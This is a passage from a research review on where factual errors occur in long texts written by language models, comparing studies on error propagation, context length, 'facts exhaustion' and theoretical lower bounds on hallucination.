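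Another method, AdaCAD, adjusts how much the source influences each word during generation. Its sensitivity was 15.8, the worst of all, because the earlier bins improved to between 0.77 and 0.82 while the last fifth stayed at 0.64. A high sensitivity therefore doesn't always mean that the end of the text got worse.

### Summaries of several documents

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, also found more hallucinations towards the end of summaries, but they defined hallucinations differently. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for a bulleted list of what the documents said about a particular subtopic. GPT-4o mini then compared each bullet with a list of the relevant points in the documents, and a bullet that matched none of them counted as hallucinated.

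By this measure, average hallucination rates ran from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. Later bullets were more likely to fail regardless of how many documents the model had to read. For most models, going from two documents to ten changed the overall rate by no more than five percentage points.

A bullet can match nothing on the list and still be true. When Belem and colleagues checked more than 700 bullets by hand, most of the errors were either failures to follow instructions, such as off-topic or redundant points, or generic statements that only paraphrased the topic. The late rise may therefore be largely a rise in padding. The prompt didn't specify how many points to find, and when asked about a subtopic that the documents never discussed, GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%.

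A model that keeps writing after it runs out of relevant points will list its best bullets first and end with filler. Yang and colleagues' method would give a high score to an off-topic bullet if the document supported it. Both studies found that summaries get worse towards the end, but they may be detecting different faults.

### Biographies written from memory

The hand-checked biographies in Min and colleagues' study became less accurate as they went on. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of prompt with six later models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large. The researchers requested biographies of 500 people, removed answers where a model declined, and sampled 100 of the remaining biographies per model. GPT-3.5 split these into claims, and a version of Min and colleagues'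 automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia.

The biographies were longer than the earlier ones, averaging from 41 claims for Claude to 67.5 for Gemini. Tu and colleagues tested the method on the hand-checked biographies. It reproduced the trend along the text for all three systems but misjudged PerplexityAI's overall precision.

Factual precision was highest at the beginning of the biographies. For Mixtral and Mistral Large, however, it barely changed with position, while the number of unsupported claims rose clearly from beginning to end. This could happen if the later parts contain more claims. Someone who checks whole paragraphs would then find more errors near the end, even though each late claim would be about as likely to be unsupported as an early one.

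Some of the rise in numbers could come from how Tu and colleagues assigned sentences to fifths. They divided each sentence's number by the total number of sentences, so the third sentence of six had a position of 50%. This rule puts one sentence of a six-sentence biography in the first fifth and two in the last. If the plotted numbers are totals for each fifth, the last fifth would contain more errors even if every sentence were equally reliable.

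The missing biographies also make the models hard to compare. The filter removed 42% of Claude's answers and 30% of Gemini's, but only 0.4% of Mixtral's. If Claude and Gemini mainly declined to write about obscure people, their curves cover better-known subjects than Mixtral's does.

Tu and colleagues then tested whether the models had less knowledge about their later claims. They turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer, and had the model that wrote the claim judge the answer true, false or "none of the above". The "Self-Known" score, K, is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and the "Self-Unknown" score, U, is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect.

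These scores can be used to estimate factual precision, p. The model accepts K of its supported claims and 1 − U of its unsupported ones. If the total share that it accepts equals its precision, then

p = K × p + (1 − U) × (1 − p),

which rearranges to

p = (1 − U) ÷ (2 − U − K).

For ChatGPT, this estimate followed the hand-checked curve closely. When "none of the above" was offered, ChatGPT stopped approving many supported claims, more often those late in the biography. This suggests that the later details were less familiar to it even when it had them right. In the newer models, the two scores changed little with position. The formula gives constant precision when the scores are constant, which fits Mixtral and Mistral Large.

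However, the formula depends on a strong assumption. If a model accepts all its supported claims (K = 1), the estimated precision is 100% even if the model also accepts most of its unsupported claims. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate fails for an overconfident model.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the rising number of errors. When GPT-4 and Gemini received relevant Wikipedia passages with the prompt, they made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose later in the text. Tu and colleagues suspect that early errors lead to later ones. However, their error counts would also rise if the models made more claims towards the end, and it takes controlled experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

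### Short answers with no late rise

One survey contradicts this pattern. In an appendix to *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) plotted the share of false claims against relative position and saw no systematic increase towards the end. The texts were answers by Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy declined in Yang and colleagues' study, to questions about subjects that real users had asked about but Wikipedia did not cover. A larger Llama model checked the claims against evidence collected for each subject.

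Vazhentsev and colleagues grouped the answers by length and found no late rise in errors, either in answers of up to six claims or in those of seven to 12. There were too few longer answers for a reliable analysis. The paper is mainly about programs that detect false claims, and its significance tests compare those programs with one another. It reports the lack of a late rise in one sentence, without testing the trend, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

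Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict, but length might. Min and colleagues' biographies had roughly one claim for every four words. At that density, 12 claims take up about 50 words, while Llama's short summaries in Yang and colleagues' study, which averaged 279 words, would contain about 70 claims. This comparison is rough because the two teams split their texts differently, but accuracy may start to fall only beyond the length of the 12-claim answers.

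The tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues measured faithfulness, while Vazhentsev and colleagues measured whether claims from memory were true. Writing from memory doesn't by itself remove the decline, since Min and colleagues found one in biographies written that way. But biographies tend to open with their best-known facts. If answers about other subjects don't, their accuracy starts lower and has less room to fall.

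The third possible explanation is a filter that removed vague claims. It cut the dataset by more than a fifth, from 46,605 claims to 36,427. A Llama model kept only claims that clearly identified their subject and stated something specific to it, whether or not they were true. The rejected examples about the musician Moby include "He rose to international fame" and "The album *Play* came out in 1999". The second gives a checkable date, but the filter rejected it because it doesn't name the artist.

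Writers usually name their subject at the start and then switch to pronouns, so a filter like this could remove more late claims than early ones. Suppose the last third of a set of answers has 50 claims, 15 of them false. If the filter removes 20 claims, nine of them false, the error rate drops from 30% to 20%, which could hide a rise in errors late in the text. If more than 14 of the 20 removed claims are true, the error rate goes up instead, and the filter could exaggerate a late rise. Plotting the same answers with and without the filter would show whether it had either effect.

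### Image captions

Errors can become more common within a few sentences, so length alone can't explain the increase. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) analyzed 1,500 image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. They counted each sentence as one claim, for a total of 4,989 claims and an average of 3.3 per caption. An automatic evaluator checked whether the objects named in each caption were in the picture.

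| Position of the claim | Object mentions that were wrong | Claims with at least one wrong object, among those naming an object |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12% | 6.67% |
| Second | 6.81% | 10.47% |
| Third | 9.74% | 13.60% |
| Fourth or later | 17.92% | 19.90% |

An object mentioned in the fourth claim or later was more than four times as likely to be wrong as one mentioned in the first. Some of this difference may come from comparing different captions, since only the longer ones have a fourth claim. If the model writes more about crowded or confusing pictures, the last row would cover harder pictures than the first. Restricting all four rows to captions with at least four claims would remove that problem.

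Han and colleagues used the pattern to reduce errors. Their method measures how much the picture raises the probability of each claim after the first, and cuts the caption off at the first claim where the increase is too small. The share of captions with a wrong object fell by half, from 21.9% to 10.9%, but the share of object mentions that were wrong fell by less than a fifth, from 7.1% to 5.8%. Much of the improvement per caption therefore comes from shorter captions, which mention fewer objects.

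LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Captions of three or four sentences are also a poor guide to error rates in documents of several pages, particularly when the only error counted is a missing object.

### Research reports and current models

Research agents search the web and compile what they find into reports long enough that a guide to error-prone sections would save substantial work. The benchmark in *DeepFact* (2026) could help researchers develop such a guide. It contains claims from these reports, each with its source report, a label and an explanation that other researchers can challenge. Researchers could locate each claim in its report and compare error rates across introductions, findings and conclusions.

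*DeepFact* mainly tests automatic checkers. The checker released with it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate on the benchmark than SAFE, an earlier program that checks claims by searching the web. A difference that large also matters when measuring accuracy by position. If a weak checker makes more mistakes on conclusions, which often combine several sources, than on introductions, measured accuracy could fall towards the end of a report that is equally accurate throughout.

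None of the surveys described here breaks down errors by section of a research report or plots error rate by position for a frontier model released in 2026. The models they plot date from 2024 or earlier. Whether current frontier models also become less accurate towards the end of a long text remains an open question.

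## Experiments that vary length, context and topic

A curve of accuracy by position shows where errors occur but not why, because several things change together as a text goes on. The facts become less familiar, the preceding text gets longer, and it probably contains more mistakes that can influence the next claim. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change one and hold the others fixed.

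Zhao and colleagues did this for three hypotheses:

- **Error propagation:** an early false claim makes later claims more likely to be false.
- **Long context:** the more text the model has to take into account, the less accurate it becomes, even if all of that text is true.
- **Facts exhaustion:** the model uses the facts it knows best first and falls back on less certain ones as the text continues.

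Their experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and mostly the 183 people from Min and colleagues' biographies.

### Longer texts on request

The simplest experiment varied only the requested length. The factual precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, so the error rate rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

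The three biography figures allow an estimate of where the extra errors are. Suppose a 200-word biography contains everything in the 100-word version plus 100 new words, with the same number of claims per word. The new words would then have a precision of 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9%. By the same reasoning, the next 300 words would average 89.4%. Accuracy would drop after the first hundred words and then barely change. This estimate is rough because the shorter and longer versions may differ from the first sentence on, but a direct measurement from another of the experiments shows a similar pattern.

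### Errors that lead to further errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that one error produces another. The researchers wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions asking whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no", often chose wrongly, and then defended the wrong answer with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

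In a separate session, Zhang and colleagues asked each model about the claims it had used as justification. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These errors apparently came from keeping the justification consistent with the first word of the answer rather than from a lack of knowledge. Since every claim in this session was false, a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

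Zhang and colleagues designed the questions to produce this behavior. A model that wrongly says a prime number is not prime can only defend that answer with a false factorization, whereas few claims in a biography depend so directly on an earlier one. They suspected that snowballing also happens in open-ended writing, but did not test it there.

Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of each biography. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from either the original sentence or the false one.

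| Opening | Precision of first sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false opening lowered the precision of the second sentence by half a point. Over the rest of the text, precision was 0.38 points higher than after a true opening, which is about what chance alone would produce with roughly 60 later claims per biography.

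In the top row, precision falls by about five points between the first and second sentences, and the average for everything after the first sentence is only another 1.2 points lower. Most of the decline in these biographies therefore happens by the second sentence, so a checker would gain little by concentrating on the last page.

The falsified sentence is a fairly weak test of whether errors propagate. A birth date that is wrong by a year perhaps affects only the subject's age at a few events. A wrong profession would affect much more of the biography, and a model that continued from it might fabricate a whole career.

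A model can copy a false statement when a later claim depends on it directly. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) put false statements about capitals, currencies and similar facts into short texts and then asked for those facts. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases. The examples in the prompt had told it to answer only from the text, so this is closer to following instructions than to making an error, but it shows how strongly a statement in the context can determine the next answer.

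### Why errors come in clusters

Zhao and colleagues also looked for propagation in unaltered biographies. They turned each biography into a series of zeros (supported claims) and ones (unsupported claims) and calculated its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the value a fixed number of claims later. The coefficient was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims further apart, so they concluded that propagation is weak and brief.

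A coefficient of 0.1 is less trivial than it looks. If p is the share of claims that are wrong and r is the correlation between neighbors, then in a long, stable series

risk after a wrong claim = p + r × (1 − p)

risk after a correct claim = p × (1 − r).

With p = 9% and r = 0.1, a claim has about an 18% chance of being wrong if the previous claim was wrong, and about 8% if it was correct. A reader who finds an error in such a text has reason to check the next claim carefully, because it is about twice as likely to be wrong as the average claim.

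*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports similar clusters in open models but draws the opposite conclusion, that errors snowball, and faster in bigger models. Chakrabarti had four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 write answers on open-ended topics, and a Claude model with web search labelled the claims. To avoid comparing easy topics with hard ones, he also calculated the risks using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims.

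| Model size (billions of parameters) | Risk after a supported claim | Risk after an unsupported claim | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

He bases his claim about bigger models on the ratio, which rises with every step in size. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference stays near 21 points. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim, so the same difference is larger relative to that error rate.

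Clusters of errors also don't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose a model gets 20% of claims wrong in the first half of a text and 60% in the second, and that errors are independent within each half. Across the whole text, a claim would be wrong about 50% of the time after an error and 33% of the time after a correct claim, a ratio of 1.5 even though no error caused another. Two claims from the same sentence about an obscure film would also tend to be right or wrong together.

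Even if earlier errors caused all the clustering, their effect would fade too quickly to explain a long decline in accuracy. If each claim depends only on the one before it, the added risk shrinks by the same factor at every step. It would fall from 21 points one claim after an error to about four points after two claims and one point after three. The error rate would settle within a few claims and then stay level unless something else changed.

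### Breaking the chain

A stronger test of propagation is to intervene after an error. Sadi and colleagues took 111 wrong answers from three models trained to follow instructions, replaced the first false fact with the true one and let the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the false fact with a different false fact worked about as well (p = 0.38), so the improvement apparently didn't depend on the replacement being true and isn't strong evidence for propagation. Because the experiment started from answers known to be wrong, the original continuations may have been unusually bad, and any rewrite may have brought them closer to average.

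The models also answered only two of the 111 questions correctly when asked for the fact by itself. By contrast, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On obscure questions, the first error seems to come from missing knowledge, so a better beginning would not help the model state the correct fact.

Chakrabarti instead ran a larger model of the same family alongside the one writing the text and compared their probabilities for the next word. When the larger model assigned a high probability to a word and the smaller model assigned it a lower one, the procedure briefly adjusted the smaller model's probabilities. The adjustment made the models' disagreement vary less across possible next words but left the average disagreement unchanged.

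The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text fell by 35% to 74% with the best setting for each model. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%, but that model had only 23 texts, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting after seeing the results. He calls the effect a ceiling because the method needs a better model. The adjustment also acted on 16 to 48 words or word parts per text, so it could prevent new errors directly as well as stop old ones from spreading.

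Another version of the experiment intervened only between one false claim and the next. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, and 33% to 39% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But every text in this test was selected because its second claim was false. In that model's mixed answers, half of all claims that follow a false one are correct, so generating the next claim again might have fixed a similar share. The experiment did not include a random change in the same gap as a control, and Sadi and colleagues' false replacements show why one is needed.

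Error propagation is easier to establish in tasks where a program can calculate the right answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built six such tasks, including matrix multiplication, in which each entry is either right or wrong. When they changed whether the model's earlier output was correct, errors propagated. The correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered more than that of the nearest entries, so the effect here extended beyond the next claim. But these tasks don't involve recalling facts, and a wrong matrix entry may affect later output differently from a wrong birth date.

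### The length of the preceding text

In Zhao and colleagues' test of the long-context hypothesis, the precision of GPT-4o's career sections hardly depended on how much text came before them. When a section on early life came first, precision went from 92.50% with 100 words of context to 92.26% with about 400. When a section on personal life came first, it rose from 92.49% with about 150 words to 92.79% with 450.

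This experiment is also evidence against the idea that early errors cause more errors much later in a text. A 400-word section on someone's early life almost certainly contains more false claims than a 100-word one, but the career section was no less accurate when it followed the longer version.

But the longest context in the test was under 500 words, about one page, so the result can't rule out an effect in a 20-page report. Amit and colleagues did find that accuracy declined as the preceding answer grew, separately from the effect of errors in it, but the decline was bounded. Such an effect could exist but be too small to detect in a one-page biography.

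*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) provides some support for an effect of order. It tested models on facts requested one at a time and several together, and almost all were more accurate when asked for only one. When asked for several, they were less accurate on the facts requested later in the prompt. This decline is harder to explain by models giving the facts they are surest of first, because the user chose which facts to ask for. But the test isolates the effect of order only if the order was random, since people who write questions may also start with the obvious facts.

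The same study found that accuracy on an item was lower after a run of wrong answers and higher after a run of correct ones. The runs of correct answers suggest that neighboring items may be similar in difficulty, because a correct date of birth does little to help a model name the school someone attended.

### Running out of familiar facts

To test exhaustion, the explanation they prefer, Zhao and colleagues kept each text at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote two texts about a person, one on their early life and one on their career. In the other, each text had 200 words on each topic, and the second text reversed the order. Both conditions produced the same number of words on each topic, but in the first the model wrote twice as many words on a topic within a single text.

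Covering two topics instead of one raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair of topics. Precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. Neither error propagation nor context length easily explains the increase, because the texts were equally long.

The same subtraction as before gives a rough size for the effect. If the first 200 words on a topic have a precision of 88.27% and all 400 have 86.02%, the second 200 have about 83.8%. For early life and personal life, precision would fall from 85.35% in the first 200 words to about 79.6% in the second 200. Both estimates again assume that the long version repeats the short one and adds to it. Zhao and colleagues did not report where in the 400 words the errors fell, so the model may instead have been less accurate from the beginning because it was writing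 in more detail.

The choice of topic mattered more than the depth. Both pairs include early life, so the 3.5-point gap between the two single-topic figures must come from the other topic in each pair. If the topics contributed equal numbers of claims, texts about careers were about seven points more precise than texts about personal lives. This fits a broader version of the hypothesis, in which precision depends on the model's knowledge of the topic, whether or not the text has exhausted that knowledge.

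One of the paper's examples doesn't fit its explanation well. GPT-4o wrote in a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, an error that Zhao and colleagues attribute to the demand for more detail. But the 100-word version had already dated this appointment to February 2010, so a lack of further facts can't be the whole explanation.

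The case for exhaustion as the *main* cause is reasonable but not settled. It relies on one model, on prompts that set the length, and on differences of two or three points, while the automatic checker disagreed with human annotators on about one claim in ten. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly examine the model's knowledge. The large drop after the first sentence is also hard to describe as gradual exhaustion, and looks more like a difference between the standard opening of a biography, with its dates and profession, and everything else.

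### Semantic drift

An earlier study found a similar pattern under another name. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, used "semantic drift" for a text's gradual loss of relevance, coherence or truth, and devised a score for how cleanly the correct claims come before the incorrect ones. For each possible cut in a text, they averaged two shares:

drift score = highest value, over all cuts, of ½ × (share of claims before the cut that are supported + share of claims after it that are unsupported)

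A text scores 1 if all its correct claims come before its incorrect ones. Llama 2 70B's biographies of 500 people averaged 0.78, and six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.79. Spataru and colleagues expected about 0.5 for a text with no clear order, and concluded that models write correct facts first and incorrect ones later.

Because the score takes the best of all cuts, it easily exceeds 0.5. Llama's biographies had about 44 claims each, of which 44.6% were supported. If a biography with that precision has a correct first claim and the other claims are in random order, cutting it after the first claim gives ½ × (100% + 57%), or about 0.78, so a correct first claim is enough to reach the average score.

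Many of the texts did have some real order, however. When Spataru and colleagues required at least three claims on each side of the cut, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. They also shuffled the labels within high-scoring texts 1,000 times, and on average fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original.

The best cut fell within the first tenth of the claims in 37% of the biographies, and its relative position did not correlate with the length of the text. This is hard to reconcile with errors building up over many paragraphs, but it fits the sudden drop after the first sentence in GPT-4o's biographies.

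Ending each text at its best cut would raise precision from 44.6% to 81.7% but remove 58% of the correct claims. Nobody could do this in practice, because finding the cut requires knowing which claims are true, but the result indicates roughly how much even a perfectly placed cut could help a checker. The part after the cut contained 92% of the errors but also made up 77% of the text, so errors were only 1.2 times as concentrated there as in the whole text (a lift of 1.2).

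### Errors that move with the content

If exhaustion causes the errors, giving a model less to write about should make them appear sooner. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* reports this effect when the picture was cropped or description was added to the prompt, in tests of three models on 500 photographs. Errors moved earlier with each sentence of description added. The paper's explanation is close to exhaustion, in that a model with fewer objects left to describe turns sooner to uncertain details.

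The added sentences also lengthen the context, so they alone can't distinguish exhaustion from the long-context hypothesis. Cropping is more convincing because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Both experiments measured how far into the description the wrong objects appeared, so neither shows that the models made more errors overall. The invented objects also tended to recur. Across five different prompts for the same picture, only about 30% of the invented objects, counting repeats, came up just once. If random errors were leading to further errors, the objects should have varied more.

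The comparison with biographies is loose because a model can run out of objects to describe in a photograph in a way that it can't run out of remembered facts about a famous person.

### Declines that exhaustion may not explain

Chakrabarti argues that missing knowledge can't explain why accuracy declines within a text. He modeled the chance that a claim is supported as a function of its relative position in the text, with a separate baseline for each answer so that difficult subjects wouldn't distort the estimated trend. In 20 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, errors became significantly more common towards the end. His main measure is the *relative* rise in the error rate from start to end, which can look large when the starting rate is low. The table converts this measure into error rates for the Qwen3 models on open-ended topics.

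| Model size (billions of parameters) | Estimated error rate at the start | At the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% |
| 14 | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32 | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

From the start of an answer to its end, the error rate rises by the most percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by somewhat fewer for the three larger ones. The largest model is the most accurate at both the start and the end of its answers. However, the ratio of the error rate at the end to the rate at the start increases with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model's answers, a claim at the end is about two and a half times as likely to be wrong as one at the start, so position is more useful for sorting its claims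 than for sorting the smallest model's.

These declines are much larger than GPT-4o's in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Chakrabarti used smaller models and different topics, and sampled each word at random in proportion to its probability, whereas Zhao and colleagues always used GPT-4o's most probable word. Any of these differences could contribute to the larger declines.

Chakrabarti also argues against missing knowledge as the cause by comparing subjects that have a Wikipedia page with subjects that don't. The decline was significant for ten of 11 models in the first group and for six of 11 in the second. He reasons that if the models simply lacked knowledge, the decline should be worst for subjects without a page. But exhaustion would also produce a decline for well-known subjects, perhaps a steeper one. A model that knows a great deal about someone starts out accurate and so has more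 room to get worse, while a model that knows almost nothing is unreliable from the first sentence. Spataru and colleagues saw something similar among lesser-known people. Some biographies began with a few correct facts and then went wrong, while others mixed right and wrong claims throughout.

### What each cause would mean for a checker

Which claims to check first depends on what causes the errors. The predictions below are inferences from the hypotheses, and the experiments have tested only parts of them.

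| Main cause | Where errors should be most common | A late section on a new, familiar topic should be |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | just after another error, above all in claims that depend on it | affected only by earlier errors that bear on it |
| Long context | far from the start of the text | less accurate than the same section placed early |
| Facts exhaustion | deep within a topic, and sooner for rarer subjects | as accurate as if it had come first |

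If the exhaustion hypothesis is right, depth within a topic should predict errors better than distance from the start. In a ten-section report, the error rate would rise through each section and drop back at the next heading. A curve over the whole report, like those in the automated surveys, would average these rises together and might look almost flat. It would then make more sense to check the later claims in every section than the last fifth of the document.

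The career sections that stayed near 92.5% support the prediction that accuracy recovers with a new topic, at least within a page or so. The comparison of one topic with two supports the prediction about depth. Neither experiment recorded how far into its own section each false claim stood, which a checker would need to know. A researcher could measure this by asking for the same sections in random order and recording how far each claim is from the start of the text and from the start of its section.

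A checker would probably benefit only modestly from focusing on later text. The earlier subtraction implies that the second 200 words GPT-4o wrote on a topic would contain about 58% of that topic's errors, or about 1.16 times the share expected if errors were spread evenly. The seven-point gap between careers and personal lives suggests that a checker might do just as well by sorting the sections by subject.

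## Theory and tests of error on rarely mentioned facts

The exhaustion hypothesis assumes that a model has learned some facts better than others, which would also explain why the precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as their subjects became rarer. Two theoretical papers explain why a model would make such errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a minimum error rate for certain kinds of fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

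### Arbitrary facts and facts seen once

A fact is arbitrary if nobody can work it out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Someone who hasn't read it can't distinguish it from thousands of similar false sentences. Birthdays are also arbitrary. A model that has learned how numbers work can judge the inequality 572 < 120523 without having seen it before, so that fact isn't arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

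A model can state an arbitrary fact reliably only if the fact was in its training text, so its error rate depends on how many facts that text lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but they can be estimated with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item drawn will be new is roughly the share of draws so far that produced an item seen exactly once.

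Suppose a training text states birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two little-known people once each. Two of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 20% of further birthday statements would concern someone new. The estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people, which would give 50%. Ten statements are too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of statements n grows.

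### The lower bound

Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once the singleton rate, sr. In their setting, each of N training examples pairs a question, such as a request for someone's birthday, with either the correct answer or "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible ones and has no connection with the answers to other questions. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on these examples satisfies

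error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday) and δ measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Here, δ takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from.

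Suppose there are 100 million examples, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a birthday. Then

error rate ≥ 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ = 18% − δ.

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong birthday in at least 18% of its responses. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20%, so the lower bound can't be much higher than 18%. With one million examples, the correction for sample size grows to 11.8 points and the lower bound drops to about 7.7%, and with 10,000 examples there is no lower bound.

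The error rate has a floor because a calibrated model imitates the kind of text it was trained on, and such text often gives birthdays of people who don't appear in the training data. The model therefore also gives birthdays for people missing from its data, and each guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

These errors concern facts that the model never saw. The facts it saw once are used only to estimate how many others are missing. To show that the floor can't be much higher, Kalai and Vempala construct a model that memorizes every fact in its training text, including those mentioned once, and makes mistakes only about the rest. The theory therefore doesn't predict that a fact mentioned once is riskier than one mentioned twice. It applies to entity rarity only indirectly. When people write little about a group of subjects, more of the facts about them are probably missing from the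 training text, which would raise the floor for that group. Kalai and Vempala also prove a separate floor for each type of fact, based on that type's share of facts seen once.

Their earlier version has no questions or refusals, but it requires other conditions, namely that each document contains at most one fact, all the training text is true, false alternatives vastly outnumber true ones, and no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

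### Premises that fail for chatbots

The bound matters mainly for base models, which have only learned to imitate text. Companies train chatbots further, and this can reduce calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less well calibrated after it.

A chatbot could avoid every error in the birthday example by answering "I don't know" about anyone missing from its training text. It would be miscalibrated, because the text it learned from gives dates for such people. δ would be about 20%, so the bound would no longer require any errors.

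Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots guess when unsure because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The theorem also assumes that a model learns facts only from its training examples. A model that finds the right web page while writing has the fact available, however rare. If the search fails, the model must again either guess or decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still favors guessing.

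The theory fits long texts less well than single answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, which doesn't give an error rate per claim. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less than the bound they prove implies, because a document can contain several facts.

### A test with controlled training text

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns controlled how often each fact appeared and trained simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which explains how the share of false records could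 stay so far below the share of records seen once.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. To test the role of calibration, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, with a singleton rate of about 28%. This made one model, T5-Small, less well calibrated and cut its hallucination rate by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them. Miscalibration lowers the formula's lower bound on hallucinations, but in these tests it didn't reliably lower the actual rate.

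### Subjects that real users ask about

The first large tests on real facts used short answers. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how often the entities in two sets of factual questions appeared in training text. Mallen and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions with the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of supporting training documents in Kandpal and colleagues' study and with the subject's popularity on PopQA.

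*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested longer answers using 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots. The names ranged from Nigeria to a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models wrote a paragraph about each one, and an automatic checker compared the claims with web pages collected in advance. The researchers estimated each name's rarity by its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the name a lower probability.

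All eight models with a breakdown of results did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Models without web search also did worse on subjects with rarer names. However, both comparisons use a strict score, which gives a text 1 point if every claim is supported and 0 if any claim is unsupported or the model declines to answer. A model that declined to write about obscure subjects would therefore show the same drop as one that invented facts about them. Claude 3 Opus had one of the largest drops for rare names, but it declined about one request in six, so its drop may partly reflect refusals.

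### How abstention hides the hardest cases

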